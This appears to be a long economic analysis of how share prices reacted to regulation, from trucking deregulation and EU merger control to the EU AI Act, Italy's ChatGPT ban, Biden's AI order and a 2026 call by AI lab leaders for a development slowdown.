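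Changes in tax and accounting rules explain some of the railroads' gain, but Rose thought it unlikely that profits would have improved so much without deregulation. Railroad owners and most of their customers gained because costs fell even faster than prices. An investor deciding which shares to buy when the ICC stopped regulating the two industries would have had to know what its rules restricted, not just that it regulated both.

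The law that created the ICC had also helped both some shippers and some railroads. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987), in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, studied its limits on charging more for a short trip than for a longer one on the same line. Share prices supported their view that the limits benefited some railroads as well as short-distance shippers, who often had only one railroad to choose from. They therefore treated the public-interest and private-interest accounts of the law as complementary.

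### Testing the regulator instead of the rule

A regulator can also favour particular companies when it decides individual cases. The European Commission reviews large mergers and can block them or demand changes, including when the buyer is foreign. The research on rivals' shares suggests that a merger that will intensify competition should usually lower competitors' share prices. A regulator that cares about customers would welcome such a merger, while one that protects local firms would oppose it.

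Aktas, de Bodt and Roll (2007), in *Is European M&A Regulation Protectionist?*, applied this reasoning to 290 mergers proposed between 1990 and 2000. The European Commission was more likely to intervene against a foreign buyer when the merger announcement had lowered European rivals' share prices. They wrote that this raised a suspicion of protectionism. They had been more confident in an earlier draft, titled *European M&A Regulation is Protectionist*, which called the findings "unambiguous".

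The more cautious wording is better because a fall in rivals' share prices can also be a sign of exclusion. If the Commission intervened against foreign buyers to prevent exclusion, the same correlation would appear even though the intervention protected customers.

Other studies of the Commission further weaken the charge of protectionism. *Market response to European regulation of business combinations* (Aktas, de Bodt and Roll, 2004) found that a buyer's nationality did not affect the chance of intervention, though investors expected intervention to cost non-European buyers more. *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?* (Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick, 2018) examined more than 5,000 mergers from 1990 to 2014, and *Can EU merger control resist the turn towards protectionism?* (Bradford, 2023) reported that this record gave no evidence of systematic protectionism. These findings don't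 rule out the pattern from the 1990s, because the Commission could have opposed foreign and European buyers equally often overall while choosing the foreign buyers that most threatened local firms.

In *The Political Economy of European Merger Control*, Duso, Neven and Röller (2007) used rivals' share prices to look for mistakes in 164 European Commission merger decisions. They treated a merger as anticompetitive if rivals' shares gained when it was announced. This let them identify harmful mergers that the Commission had allowed and harmless ones that it had opposed. Consumer protection did not fully explain the decisions, which also depended on factors such as the country, the industry and how the Commission defined the market. They found no evidence that the merging firms' interests influenced the decisions.

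The apparent error rate depends on how well share prices identify harmful mergers. If the share-price test misjudges 30% of mergers, a regulator that never made a mistake would seem to be wrong 30% of the time. Comparing decisions is more reliable, because random errors in the test should not correlate with a merging firm's country or political influence. If a regulator approved or delayed many AI models, a study could similarly check whether its decisions correlated with the losses that each release caused favoured competitors.

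### When the regulator punishes a dominant firm

European antitrust cases are a simpler comparison because the regulator has accused an incumbent of using its power to harm competition. In *The Wealth Effects of the Abuse of Dominance Enforcement*, Ocepek (2026) studied 18 listed companies that the European Commission found had abused a dominant position between 1990 and 2014. On the day of the decision and the day after, their shares lost an average of 1.3% relative to the market. Over a longer window that began 20 trading days before the decision, they lost 5.6%, so some investors had probably expected it. Later court rulings had no clear effect.

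The fines were too small to explain most of these losses. Before a 2004 reform of European competition law, the median fine was 0.13% of a listed company's value and the mean was 0.3%, but shares fell by 2.4% over two days. Investors may have expected the companies to lose monopoly profits, or to face lawsuits from customers and competitors. The two companies that received a fine and specific orders to change their conduct lost 8.4% over eleven days, compared with 3.7% for the 14 that received only a fine. That fits the idea that having to change its conduct costs a company more than a fine does, but two companies are far too few to establish it.

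After the reform, fines rose but the two-day reaction disappeared. Ocepek interprets this as weaker deterrence, but investors may also have anticipated the news better. The eight companies in the later group still lost 4.5% over the window that began 20 days earlier, although only one of the two statistical tests found that loss significant. The sample also leaves out the Commission's large cases against Google, which would be the most relevant to AI.

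A loss for the punished company still doesn't show that anyone else gained. Ocepek cites a study by George Bittlingmayer and Thomas Hazlett of 159 computer companies during US antitrust action against Microsoft in the 1990s. An index of computer shares rose when the government suffered setbacks. If Microsoft had been harming the rest of the industry, its legal victories should have lowered other companies' shares. But many computer companies sold products that worked with Microsoft's software, so they could gain from its success even if its direct competitors or customers lost. Nvidia has a similar relationship with the AI labs that buy its chips, so its share price is a poor guide to how the labs' challengers would fare.

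### Banks too big to fail

A company can benefit simply from being singled out by a regulator. In September 1984, a few months after the US government rescued the bank Continental Illinois, the Comptroller of the Currency told Congress that some banks were too big to fail and that the government would protect all their deposits. The Wall Street Journal named eleven of them. *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects* (O'Hara and Shaw, 1990) found that shares in those eleven gained about 1.3% on average, while banks left off the list lost value.

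They also found that investors reacted to the newspaper's version of the policy, not the one the Comptroller intended. Similarly, the market's reaction on the day an AI rule is reported may depend more on which companies investors believe the rule covers than on which companies the legal text covers.

This case supports the point that an official designation can move value from unlisted firms to listed ones, and critics of AI regulation could use it to argue that a list of frontier developers would help the companies on it. But it doesn't show that a frontier designation would have this effect, because the banks gained from an implied government guarantee. Depositors and lenders accept a lower interest rate from a bank they expect the government to rescue. A law that requires a lab to test its models and report the results gives the lab's lenders no such guarantee.

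The insurer MetLife may be a closer comparison. In 2014 US regulators designated it as systemically important, which meant stricter supervision without an explicit guarantee. MetLife sued, and its shares rose about 5% on the day a judge struck down the designation in March 2016. Investors evidently thought the burden of the designation outweighed any benefit.

A frontier designation could still become valuable if customers took it as proof of quality, if government agencies bought only from designated labs, or if investors expected the government to rescue those labs. Researchers could test for this by comparing labs just above the threshold with labs just below it, though few of these labs have publicly traded shares. They could also compare the labs' borrowing rates, since lenders who expect a rescue should accept lower interest.

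### Deregulation across the whole economy

Studies of individual industries can't show how often regulation protects incumbents, because economists tend to study industries where they already suspect it does. Cascaldi-Garcia and Iacoviello (2026) instead measured deregulation across the US economy from 1960 to 2025 in a Federal Reserve paper, *Quantifying Deregulation and its Economic Effects*. They searched the New York Times for articles that mentioned both regulation and the economy, and found about 611,000. They then used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to rate how central deregulation was to each article, based on its first 3,000 characters, and to classify whether the article was about a demand for deregulation, a proposal or an enacted measure.

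The model's scores correlated at 0.69 with human scores on a random sample. The news index also moved nearly a year before a similar index built from official rules and executive orders, which makes it better suited to studying share prices.

Cascaldi-Garcia and Iacoviello then built indexes for different sectors and matched them to the returns of 49 industry portfolios. When news of deregulation in an industry rose unexpectedly, that industry's shares rose immediately. If regulation mostly protected incumbents, the shares should have fallen, as they did in trucking. They attribute the rise to deregulation having more often lowered companies' costs or raised their profits than opened their markets to new competitors.

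This counts against the strong version of Stigler's theory, in which industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. It agrees with Kundu's finding that heavily regulated companies gained after the 2016 election. But shares can rise on average after deregulation news even if many of the rules protected incumbents. Suppose 80% of the news is about cutting costs and raises an industry's shares by 1%, while the other 20% is about letting in competitors and lowers them by 2%. The average effect is a gain of 0.4%, though a fifth of the measures remove protections that incumbents valued. Kundu found a hint of such a mixture, since companies in concentrated markets gained less from the prospect of deregulation.

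An industry's average return can also hide the kind of transfer from small companies to large ones that Sacks alleges, and the portfolios don't include private challengers. Textile firms' attachment to the cotton-dust standard also suggests that removing a rule doesn't always reverse the effect of adopting it.

For AI, the Federal Reserve result is best used as a starting guess that a new rule will probably cost the companies it covers money. The trucking evidence gives a reason to revise that guess when a rule limits who may enter the market, as a licence would if an agency could refuse it to protect existing developers. A duty to fix a dangerous model before releasing it would not limit entry unless the cost of proving the model safe kept smaller developers out.

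## What have studies of AI rules found in share prices?

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence, and investors seem to have expected it to suit some companies better than others. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an event study published as an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, found that companies with a deeper presence in the EU and faster AI hiring had higher share returns around the proposal. The paper attributes this to "jurisdictional capital", experience with EU regulation that helps a company cope with the next EU rule.

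The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, including those used in recruitment and credit scoring. The IMF paper found a stronger effect for high-risk AI and for companies with a stable, concentrated EU presence or earlier compliance experience. Company size, foreign business in general and lobbying did not explain the effect.

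The result on size is some evidence against Sacks's fixed-cost argument. If the main burden were a fixed cost, large companies should have done better because of their size alone. But almost any listed company can afford an audit, so we can infer little about startups from this result.

The finding is also a comparison between companies, and it doesn't show that any of them gained. These invented returns would produce the same pattern:

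| | Slow AI hiring | Fast AI hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Little EU business | 0% | −2% |
| Deep EU business | −1% | −1% |

Among companies with little EU business, those that were hiring quickly for AI had returns 2 percentage points lower than the others, but returns did not vary with AI hiring among companies with extensive EU business. A regression would therefore show a 2-point benefit from combining EU presence with AI hiring, even though companies with both lost 1%.

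A short window around the official date would also miss part of the reaction, because a draft had already leaked. The blog Global Workplace Law & Policy (2021) criticised the draft on 16 April, five days before the Commission published its proposal.

### Compliance skill or protection?

The higher returns may arise because companies that know Europe's regulators can comply more cheaply, or because the Act shelters companies already established in Europe from competitors outside it. The Act binds any provider in the world whose models or systems reach EU users, and American companies are the leading suppliers. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) therefore argues that American companies bear a disproportionate share of the cost, which supports the second explanation.

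American industry groups disagreed about the proposal from the start. In Fortune (2021), Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that large US technology companies indirectly fund, called it "a damaging blow" to Europe's AI ambitions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, gave it tentative support. American companies can also operate extensively in the EU, so the IMF result doesn't show that investors expected European companies to do better than American ones.

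The paper's revenue data slightly support the idea that the Act helped some companies by raising their rivals' costs. Companies that were expanding in AI and were well established in the EU increased the EU's share of their revenue when their peers were less established there. If the Act had only made customers more willing to buy AI, the gain shouldn't have depended much on who the competitors were. It seems more likely that these companies won business from less experienced rivals.

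It fits the skill explanation too, though. Skill at compliance is worth most when competitors lack it, and customers may have moved to experienced companies because their systems were safer. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know whether the experienced companies charged more for the same product once their rivals had retreated. (A revenue share can also rise without any new European sales. If a company sells $40 million in the EU and $60 million elsewhere, and the $60 million drops to $50 million, the EU's share goes from 40% to 44%.)

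Any change in revenue that the IMF paper measured came before the requirements for high-risk systems applied. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, the same month the paper was published, but Perugini reports in *Europe's regulatory double bind* that a later EU regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, prevented this. Companies may have prepared early, and customers may have asked for proof of compliance in advance. Or the companies with deep EU roots might have grown in Europe anyway.

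Researchers can use the delay to test whether the 2021 returns reflected an advantage in meeting the high-risk requirements. If they did, the same companies' shares should have underperformed their peers' as a delay became more likely. The European Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026, but investors had probably expected the vote, so a study would also need to include earlier steps in the negotiations.

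### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Investors had much less warning of Italy's ban on ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked Italian users on 31 March 2023, after the country's data protection authority found that the service violated privacy law. OpenAI restored access on 28 April. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used the ban to estimate what the technology was worth to Italian companies.

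They counted companies in information and professional services as highly exposed, because ChatGPT could help with many tasks in those industries. They left out banks and insurers, whose shares were reacting to that spring's banking turmoil. The highly exposed companies' shares trailed the rest by 1.5% over three days and by 5.5% over the whole ban.

Some of that gap could have come from worries about AI across Europe, so they matched 228 Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in the EU or in the UK. Leaving out the control variables, their regression was

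$$R_i = b_1(Italy_i \times D_i) + b_2D_i + b_3Italy_i + e_i$$

where $R_i$ is a company's return over the ban, $Italy_i$ is 1 for Italian companies, and $D_i$ is 1 for highly exposed ones. The estimate of $b_1$ was −8.7%, which is the source of the paper's headline loss of about 9%.

Outside Italy, the exposed companies beat the others by 4.7% (the estimate of $b_2$). In Italy, they trailed the others by about 4.0%, the sum of the two coefficients. More than half of the headline loss is therefore a gain that exposed Italian companies missed, assuming they would have shared in it without the ban.

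In the same matched comparison, younger Italian companies trailed older ones by 6.8%, and smaller companies trailed larger ones by 7.1%. Bertomeu and colleagues concluded that the ban helped incumbents by taking a cheap productivity tool away from their competitors. The evidence supports a relative advantage for incumbents, but the Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction, and the researchers concede that they can't accurately estimate how it would have performed without the ban.

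This is probably the best evidence so far that an AI rule can hurt small companies more than large ones. It isn't a case of regulatory capture, since Bertomeu and colleagues note that the regulator was enforcing privacy law rather than responding to lobbying by affected professions. A rule can evidently favour incumbents even when none of them asked for it.

Some of the small companies' losses may also have come from their shares becoming more expensive to trade. During the ban, the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares widened, especially for companies with few analysts and few institutional investors. Shares that cost more to trade are worth less to investors, even if the company's profits are the same. The journal version of the study, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on these effects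 of the ban. Analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate.

The exposed companies' shares did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT came back. This is a serious problem for the larger estimates. A company worth ten times its annual profit would lose only about 0.8% of its value if it made no profit for four weeks, and losing a chatbot for four weeks should reduce its value far less. So either investors expected restrictions on AI to last much longer than the ban, or something else pushed these shares down.

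Bertomeu and colleagues prefer the first explanation, that the ban damaged confidence in the long-run prospects of Italy's AI-exposed companies. But by 6 April, according to press reports they cite, people widely expected the service to return. That should have helped the shares, yet the gap grew from 1.5% after three days to 5.5% by the end of the month. Many programmers also found ways around the ban within days. The three-day figure is probably a better guide to the ban's effect than the monthly ones, though it is noisy too.

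The study's other checks are useful. Exposed companies did not underperform when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's government debt in August 2022, and the results were similar when the comparison group included only British companies. But the study tested only one alternative event, and the regression's standard errors don't allow for Italian technology shares moving together.

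### Biden's executive order

Shares in the biggest AI companies seem to have done badly after President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the government. This is the opposite of what we would expect if safety rules favoured those companies.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (2025), Kris Shen measured companies' exposure to AI by how much managers and analysts talked about it on conference calls. Over the ten trading days after the order, the most exposed fifth of companies trailed the least exposed fifth by 1.84%. The gap shrank when Shen excluded large companies. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the most exposed companies had come out ahead by 1.49%, and that gap shrank when Shen excluded small companies.

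Shen calls companies that have used AI for a long time "AI Elites" and those just beginning to invest in it "AI Starters". The tests mostly use company size as a proxy for this difference. Shen concludes that regulation mostly affects the Elites, while new opportunities mostly affect the Starters.

The reaction to Biden's order is less certain than it looks. The standard error was about 0.74%, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.4% to a loss of 3.3%. Shen tested four events, including the 2016 and 2020 elections, which showed no significant difference. The standard correction for testing four events raises the probability of getting a result this strong by chance from 1.3% to 5.1%, just above the usual 5% threshold. The window also starts the day after the order, so it excludes the immediate reaction, and the ten days that follow include a Federal Reserve meeting and OpenAI's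 launch of GPT-4 Turbo.

Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that investors expected the order to benefit large AI companies. It is weaker evidence about challengers, because Shen's low-exposure group consists of companies that rarely discuss AI, most of which don't compete with AI developers.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which should have reversed the reaction. But US stock exchanges were closed for a holiday that day, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. A week later, Nvidia's share price fell 17% because investors were alarmed by how cheaply DeepSeek had built its models. A ten-day window after the revocation would include that fall and make deregulation look very harmful to AI companies.

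### When the risk changes instead of the profit

In every explanation so far, a rule affects the share price by changing the company's expected profits. A rule can also change the discount rate, which is the return investors demand for holding the shares. If a company's shares do badly whenever policy turns against AI, investors will pay less for them today and, on average, earn a higher return later as compensation for the risk.

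Kris Shen finds a similar pattern among large companies. From 2009 to 2024, in portfolios weighted by company value, the tenth of companies with the highest AI exposure beat the lowest tenth by 0.67% to 0.99% a month after standard adjustments. When every company counted equally, which gives small companies much more influence, the high-exposure group did worse. Shen attributes the large companies' higher returns to regulatory risk.

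Another possible explanation is that large AI companies did much better in those years than investors had expected. Shen partly addresses this with option prices, which reflect expectations in advance and still implied an expected gap of 0.45% to 0.73% a month among S&P 500 companies. But most of the estimates became insignificant under a method that allows for missing risk factors, and none of these tests can easily separate fear of regulation from the other risks of a new technology.

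In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), Yanhui Shen used news coverage instead. Shen used software to sort 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 into recurring topics, then matched those topics to an existing catalogue of AI risks. This produced daily measures of news about privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then estimated how closely each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in each measure.

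Only the misinformation measure was consistently related to returns. After adjustment, shares that moved most closely with it earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than those that moved least closely. A second type of test gave a significant result in all 30 versions.

"Misinformation" is a poor name for the measure, because its peaks came mainly from news about AI governance, including the AI Act, US executive orders, state laws and voluntary commitments by technology companies. Shen interprets a rise in the measure as a sign that AI policy has become clearer. In support, the shares that moved most closely with it belonged to companies that invested more, and such companies may have more to lose from uncertain policy.

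However, the measure tracks how much newspapers write, so a new law and its repeal could both raise it. Newspapers also write a lot about AI policy while politicians are still fighting over it, which is when policy is least clear. The catalogue's category for AI safety failures did not produce a usable measure, so the study can't show how investors price the risk that frontier safety rules are meant to reduce.

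If Shen is right about clarity, event studies of AI rules have another problem, because a law can raise a lab's share price even if it lowers the lab's profits and keeps no competitor out. Suppose a lab makes a profit of $90 billion a year and investors discount its profits at 10%, so it is worth $900 billion. A new law costs it 1% of its profit but settles a long political argument, and investors lower the discount rate to 9.8%. The lab's value rises by about 1%, to $89.1 billion ÷ 0.098, or about $909 billion.

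### Company announcements and fines

In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck (2026) examined 526 AI-related announcements made between 2015 and 2024 by companies in the STOXX Europe 600, an index of large, medium and small European companies. Shares fell by an average of 0.176% over three days. They fell less when the announcement named a specific technology, involved an AI specialist or came after ChatGPT's release. References to EU rules such as the AI Act made no significant difference.

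Investors may still care about the AI Act. They already know about it when a company mentions it, so the mention contains little news. The Commission also proposed the Act more than six years into the ten-year sample, so many of the announcements could not have referred to it.

The test may also have been too weak to detect anything but a large difference. Suppose 50 of the 526 announcements mentioned EU rules, and three-day returns had a standard deviation of 2%. The average returns of announcements that did and didn't mention EU rules would then have to differ by about 0.58 percentage points, more than three times the average reaction, to be statistically significant.

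Fines give more direct evidence about enforcement. In *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023) studied 31 fines of at least €450,000 against companies including Google, Amazon and Meta under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They treated the fines as penalties for unethical AI practices and concluded that some repeat offenders and their shareholders had become indifferent to the size of the fines and saw them as a cost of doing business.

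That may well be true, but the study's data are weak evidence for it. Its table seems to have swapped the dates of several fines. It dates Amazon's €746 million fine to February 2022 and WhatsApp's €225 million fine to March 2022, but regulators imposed them in July and September 2021. The table lists those 2021 dates beside much smaller fines for the same corporate groups. Since these are two of the four largest fines in the sample, the error could badly distort any estimate of whether the size of a fine matters.

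The fines were also tiny compared with normal share movements. Ireland's €405 million fine against Meta in September 2022 was about 0.1% of the company's value. Meta's shares had been so volatile that a reaction to this fine alone would have had to be roughly 20% over the study's eleven-day window to be distinguishable from normal movements.

### The labs missing from the samples

Most of these studies cover companies that use AI, and a rule can affect them very differently from the companies that build it. Italy's regulator acted against OpenAI, but the study used the share prices of Italian businesses that might have been OpenAI's customers. The ban hurt these businesses, which may indicate how useful ChatGPT was, but their share prices couldn't show how much OpenAI lost or whether a competing developer gained.

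The IMF paper studies an event from April 2021, which was too early to reveal much about frontier labs. OpenAI was private, Anthropic was only a few months old, and lawmakers had not yet added separate rules for general-purpose models to the proposal. The STOXX Europe 600 excludes the American labs and Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, which is private. Kris Shen's sample of US companies can include Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, but their share prices also reflect their advertising, software and cloud computing businesses.

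Borri and colleagues studied model releases from labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but even their study doesn't fill this gap, because it used the share prices of companies exposed to AI, not of the lab behind each release.

In June 2026, the US government took one of the most direct oversight actions against a frontier lab by imposing export controls on Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model. The controls technically covered only foreign nationals. But according to GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions*, Anthropic cut off all public access to Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, saying it had to do so to ensure compliance. This is a very clear case of a government restricting a leading lab's product, but an event study can't measure the effect on Anthropic's share price because the company did not list its shares until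 November.

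## What did AI-linked shares do when lab leaders called for a slowdown?

The Philadelphia index of chip shares fell by 5.9% on Monday 14 September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called over the weekend for slower AI development. Shares in several cybersecurity companies rose by more than 10%. Of the three labs, only xAI had even an indirect share price, through its owner SpaceX, but investors also had to judge how a slowdown would affect the labs' suppliers, competitors and customers.

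The calls for a slowdown began on Saturday, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that asked AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models. He warned that within six to 12 months AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted companies to take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models," as quoted in International Business Times' *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors*, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not ask for a halt. Sam Altman agreed and promised to give evaluators at OpenAI the kind of access that employees have. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." In an interview that Fortune ran the same day, Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026.

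### Which shares fell and which rose

The closing prices below come from Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026), The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity stocks surge Monday as chip names take a beating* (2026). Prices for the hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres, come from Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). Prices for power suppliers come from Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026).

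| Group | Return on 14 September | Time in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Philadelphia index −5.9%, Nvidia −3.4%, Arm −9.3% | Close |
| Data-centre equipment | Coherent −12.5%, Hewlett Packard Enterprise −10.5% | Close |
| Data-centre power | GE Vernova −7.4%, Bloom Energy −6.8% | Early trading |
| Hyperscalers | Alphabet almost +2%, Microsoft +1.6%, Meta +1.4%, Amazon −1.6% | 11:26 a.m. |
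| Software | Autodesk +7.8%, Intuit +5.5%, Adobe +5.3% | Close |
| Cybersecurity | Zscaler +16.8%, Palo Alto Networks +13.3% | Close |
| Owners of labs or lab stakes | SpaceX −2%, SoftBank −10.7% | Close (SoftBank in Tokyo) |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | Close |

That day, The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026) reported that Meta and Amazon were each down more than 1.4%. This figure probably dates from before the New York market opened, because The Tribune's *Global AI stocks decline as top industry leaders urge for deceleration* gave it next to a price for Nasdaq futures. By 10:24 a.m., Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft were all up, according to *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls* (Tiarsmith, 2026).

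Alphabet and Meta shares probably closed higher. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reported that the S&P 500's communication services sector, of which they are by far the largest members, closed 2.79% higher. The sector could hardly have risen that much if both had fallen. However, a study that used opening prices would have shown Meta falling.

Whether the fall in chip shares was statistically significant depends on the daily noise assumed. If the chip index normally moves 1.5 times as much as the S&P 500, its abnormal return was about −5.2%. That is significant if daily noise is 2% ($z$ = −2.6) but not if it is 3% ($z$ = −1.7). The 3% figure may be closer to the truth for that autumn, since a week later the index gained 4.3% in a day, and in October it fell by about 15.7% over eight trading days.

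The split between chipmakers and the companies that buy their chips is harder to explain as ordinary noise. The two groups usually rise and fall together on AI news, but that morning the chip index was down almost 6% while Alphabet was up almost 2%.

### Other news in the same window

Roytburg warned that "everything investors dislike" was happening at once. Brent crude had risen above $108 a barrel, the yield on 10-year US government bonds had reached 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that Wednesday.

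This news probably explains some of the fall in the wider market, but not much of the split. Brent settled at $105.68, only 1% higher on the day, and the bond yield ended at 4.98%, up from 4.96% on Friday. Traders put the chance of a rate rise at about 90%, so share prices should already have reflected most of its effect.

However, interest rates may hurt AI shares more than the market model allows for. The Standard's *Nasdaq climbs as chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* attributed October's losing streak to worries about interest rates and how companies would pay for AI infrastructure. CoreWeave lost more than a quarter of its value in one week of that streak on concern about its $50 billion of debt. Chip shares had also rallied on the Friday before Amodei's essay, as Mint noted, so part of Monday's fall may have reversed that gain.

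Altman's postponement of OpenAI's share offering is a worse problem. It delayed SoftBank's chance to cash in on its stake in OpenAI, which could account for much of SoftBank's fall. It could also have lowered chip shares, since OpenAI may order fewer chips if it raises less money. Altman announced the delay and endorsed the slowdown the same weekend, so even minute-by-minute prices from Monday can't separate their effects.

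The essay also contained two kinds of news, a proposal to slow down and a warning that AI could do enormous damage on the internet. Cybersecurity companies would benefit from the warning even if nobody slowed down. Dow Jones' *MÄRKTE USA/Schwächer* attributed their gains instead to a recovery after investors had bet on AI replacing their products. That fits Zscaler, which was down for the year, but not CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks, which had each gained 104% in 2026 according to Asianet Newsable's *Cybersecurity Stocks Jump As Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Call Sharpens Focus*. Insider Monkey's *CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Rallied While AI Stocks Sank* mentions another possible cause, a security breach at the finance company Revolut.

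### Savings on data centres

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that a slowdown would hurt companies that sell AI infrastructure much more than the hyperscalers that buy it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building as long as AI keeps improving quickly, but if it doesn't, they can stop and collect the returns on what they already have. Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which sharply increased its cash flow.

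Investors were unhappy about AI spending. Reuters' *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026) blamed it for a fall in Alphabet and Amazon shares in June. The Los Angeles Times' *More drops for AI and tech stocks overshadow gains* (2026) reported that Alphabet shares fell more than 12% in late October, their worst day on record, after the company said it was burning more cash and its search business had grown more slowly than expected.

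But Amazon's shares fell on the morning of 14 September. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order*, reported that Amazon planned to spend roughly $200 billion in 2026, more than the $175 billion to $185 billion Alphabet had forecast. If savings were driving these prices, Amazon's shares should have been among those that rose the most.

Alphabet's gain also seems a little too large to be explained by saved spending. Suppose a real slowdown would cut chipmakers' value by 40%. Given the observed returns of −5.2% for chips and about +2% for Alphabet, the same slowdown would raise Alphabet's value by about 15%, however likely investors thought it was, because the probability cancels out. For a company worth $4 trillion, that is about $600 billion, or more than three years of Alphabet's planned spending. Alphabet would also lose whatever the cancelled data centres would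 have earned. Some of the money is already committed, since leases, debt and power contracts remain even if demand slows, as Ipek Ozkardeskaya of the bank Swissquote pointed out.

So savings may explain the direction of Alphabet's move, but probably not all of its size.

### Followers catching up

Dan Ives, another technology analyst, argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, software companies, Meta and other model developers can use the time to catch up. According to Roytburg, Ives also pointed out that China wasn't slowing down. Z.AI, one of China's leading labs, had raised another $5 billion that weekend.

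This would explain why Meta rose, and it predicts the opposite of what Sacks fears, because challengers gain when the leaders hold back. It explains Alphabet's gain less well, because Alphabet already builds some of the best models and still rose slightly more than Meta. But a difference of half a percentage point on one morning is well within normal random variation.

Software shares support Ives less than they first seem to. ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday had fallen in earlier sessions because investors feared competition from AI companies. A slowdown could help them even if they never trained a competitive model, because AI would take longer to replace what they sell. Companies such as Adobe and Intuit are the incumbents in design and accounting software, and the AI labs are challenging them. If the call for a slowdown protected any incumbents that day, the clearest examples were outside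 the frontier AI market.

### A slowdown as an agreement to restrict output

The explanation closest to Sacks's charge of a cartel is that rivals can earn more by slowing down together than by racing. Suppose two labs share a market with $60 billion in annual revenue, and a new generation of models would cost each of them $20 billion. If only one lab builds it, that lab takes $55 billion of the revenue. The table shows a lab's profit.

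| | Rival builds | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Lab builds | $10 billion | $35 billion |
| Lab waits | $5 billion | $30 billion |

Each lab does better by building, whatever its rival does, so both build and earn $10 billion. If both wait, they earn $30 billion. Neither can earn that by waiting alone, but an agreement binding both would triple their profits. Their suppliers would lose $40 billion in orders, and customers would pay the same as before for older models.

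The numbers in the table would be the same if the new models were dangerous, so a profitable slowdown isn't necessarily a bad one.

Luria's remark that the choice is "all-or-nothing", meaning that either everybody races or everybody agrees to slow, comes close to the cartel account. But Luria attributes the savings to hyperscalers needing less new capacity when progress slows, whereas in the cartel account a company saves because it can stop building when its rivals have stopped too.

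The shares most directly tied to the labs fell, whereas expectations of a cartel should have raised them. SpaceX fell by 2% after Musk joined the call for a slowdown, and SoftBank fell far more. Neither drop is good evidence against a cartel, since SpaceX earns much of its money elsewhere and SoftBank's price also reflected the delayed offering. Cheaper Chinese models, such as those from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, would limit what a cartel could charge, much as foreign cloth limited American mills' prices.

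Share prices from a single day can't decide between the three explanations, but what companies did afterwards might.

| Evidence | Savings on construction | Followers catch up | Restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' building plans | Cut | Kept or increased | Cut |
| Prices of AI models | Little change | Fall faster | Fall more slowly |
| Developers outside the slowdown | Little change | Gain | Gain |
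| Businesses that buy a lot of AI | Little change | Gain | Lose |

The first two rows matter most. If hyperscalers cut their plans and AI prices kept falling at the usual rate, savings would be the better explanation, but unusually firm prices alongside a cut would point to restricted output. Researchers would need to know the usual rate because computing was already getting cheaper. Ehsan reported in June that the rental price of Nvidia's H200 chip had fallen by 38%.

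The last row extends the table of predicted signs from the merger research and has the same weakness, because software companies buy a lot of AI but also compete with its sellers.

Early evidence suggests little slowdown. The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record on 21 September, 3.0% above its level on the Friday before the essay. Reuters' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and Treasury yields retreat* (2026) reported that investors pointed to signs that AI spending was still growing. These signs fit Luria's doubts about the slowdown, since the labs had not announced a moratorium on training, and Deutsche Bank's view that companies were unlikely to step back voluntarily while rivals pushed ahead. Oil prices and bond yields also fell that day, so the recovery doesn't prove that investors had changed their minds about a slowdown.

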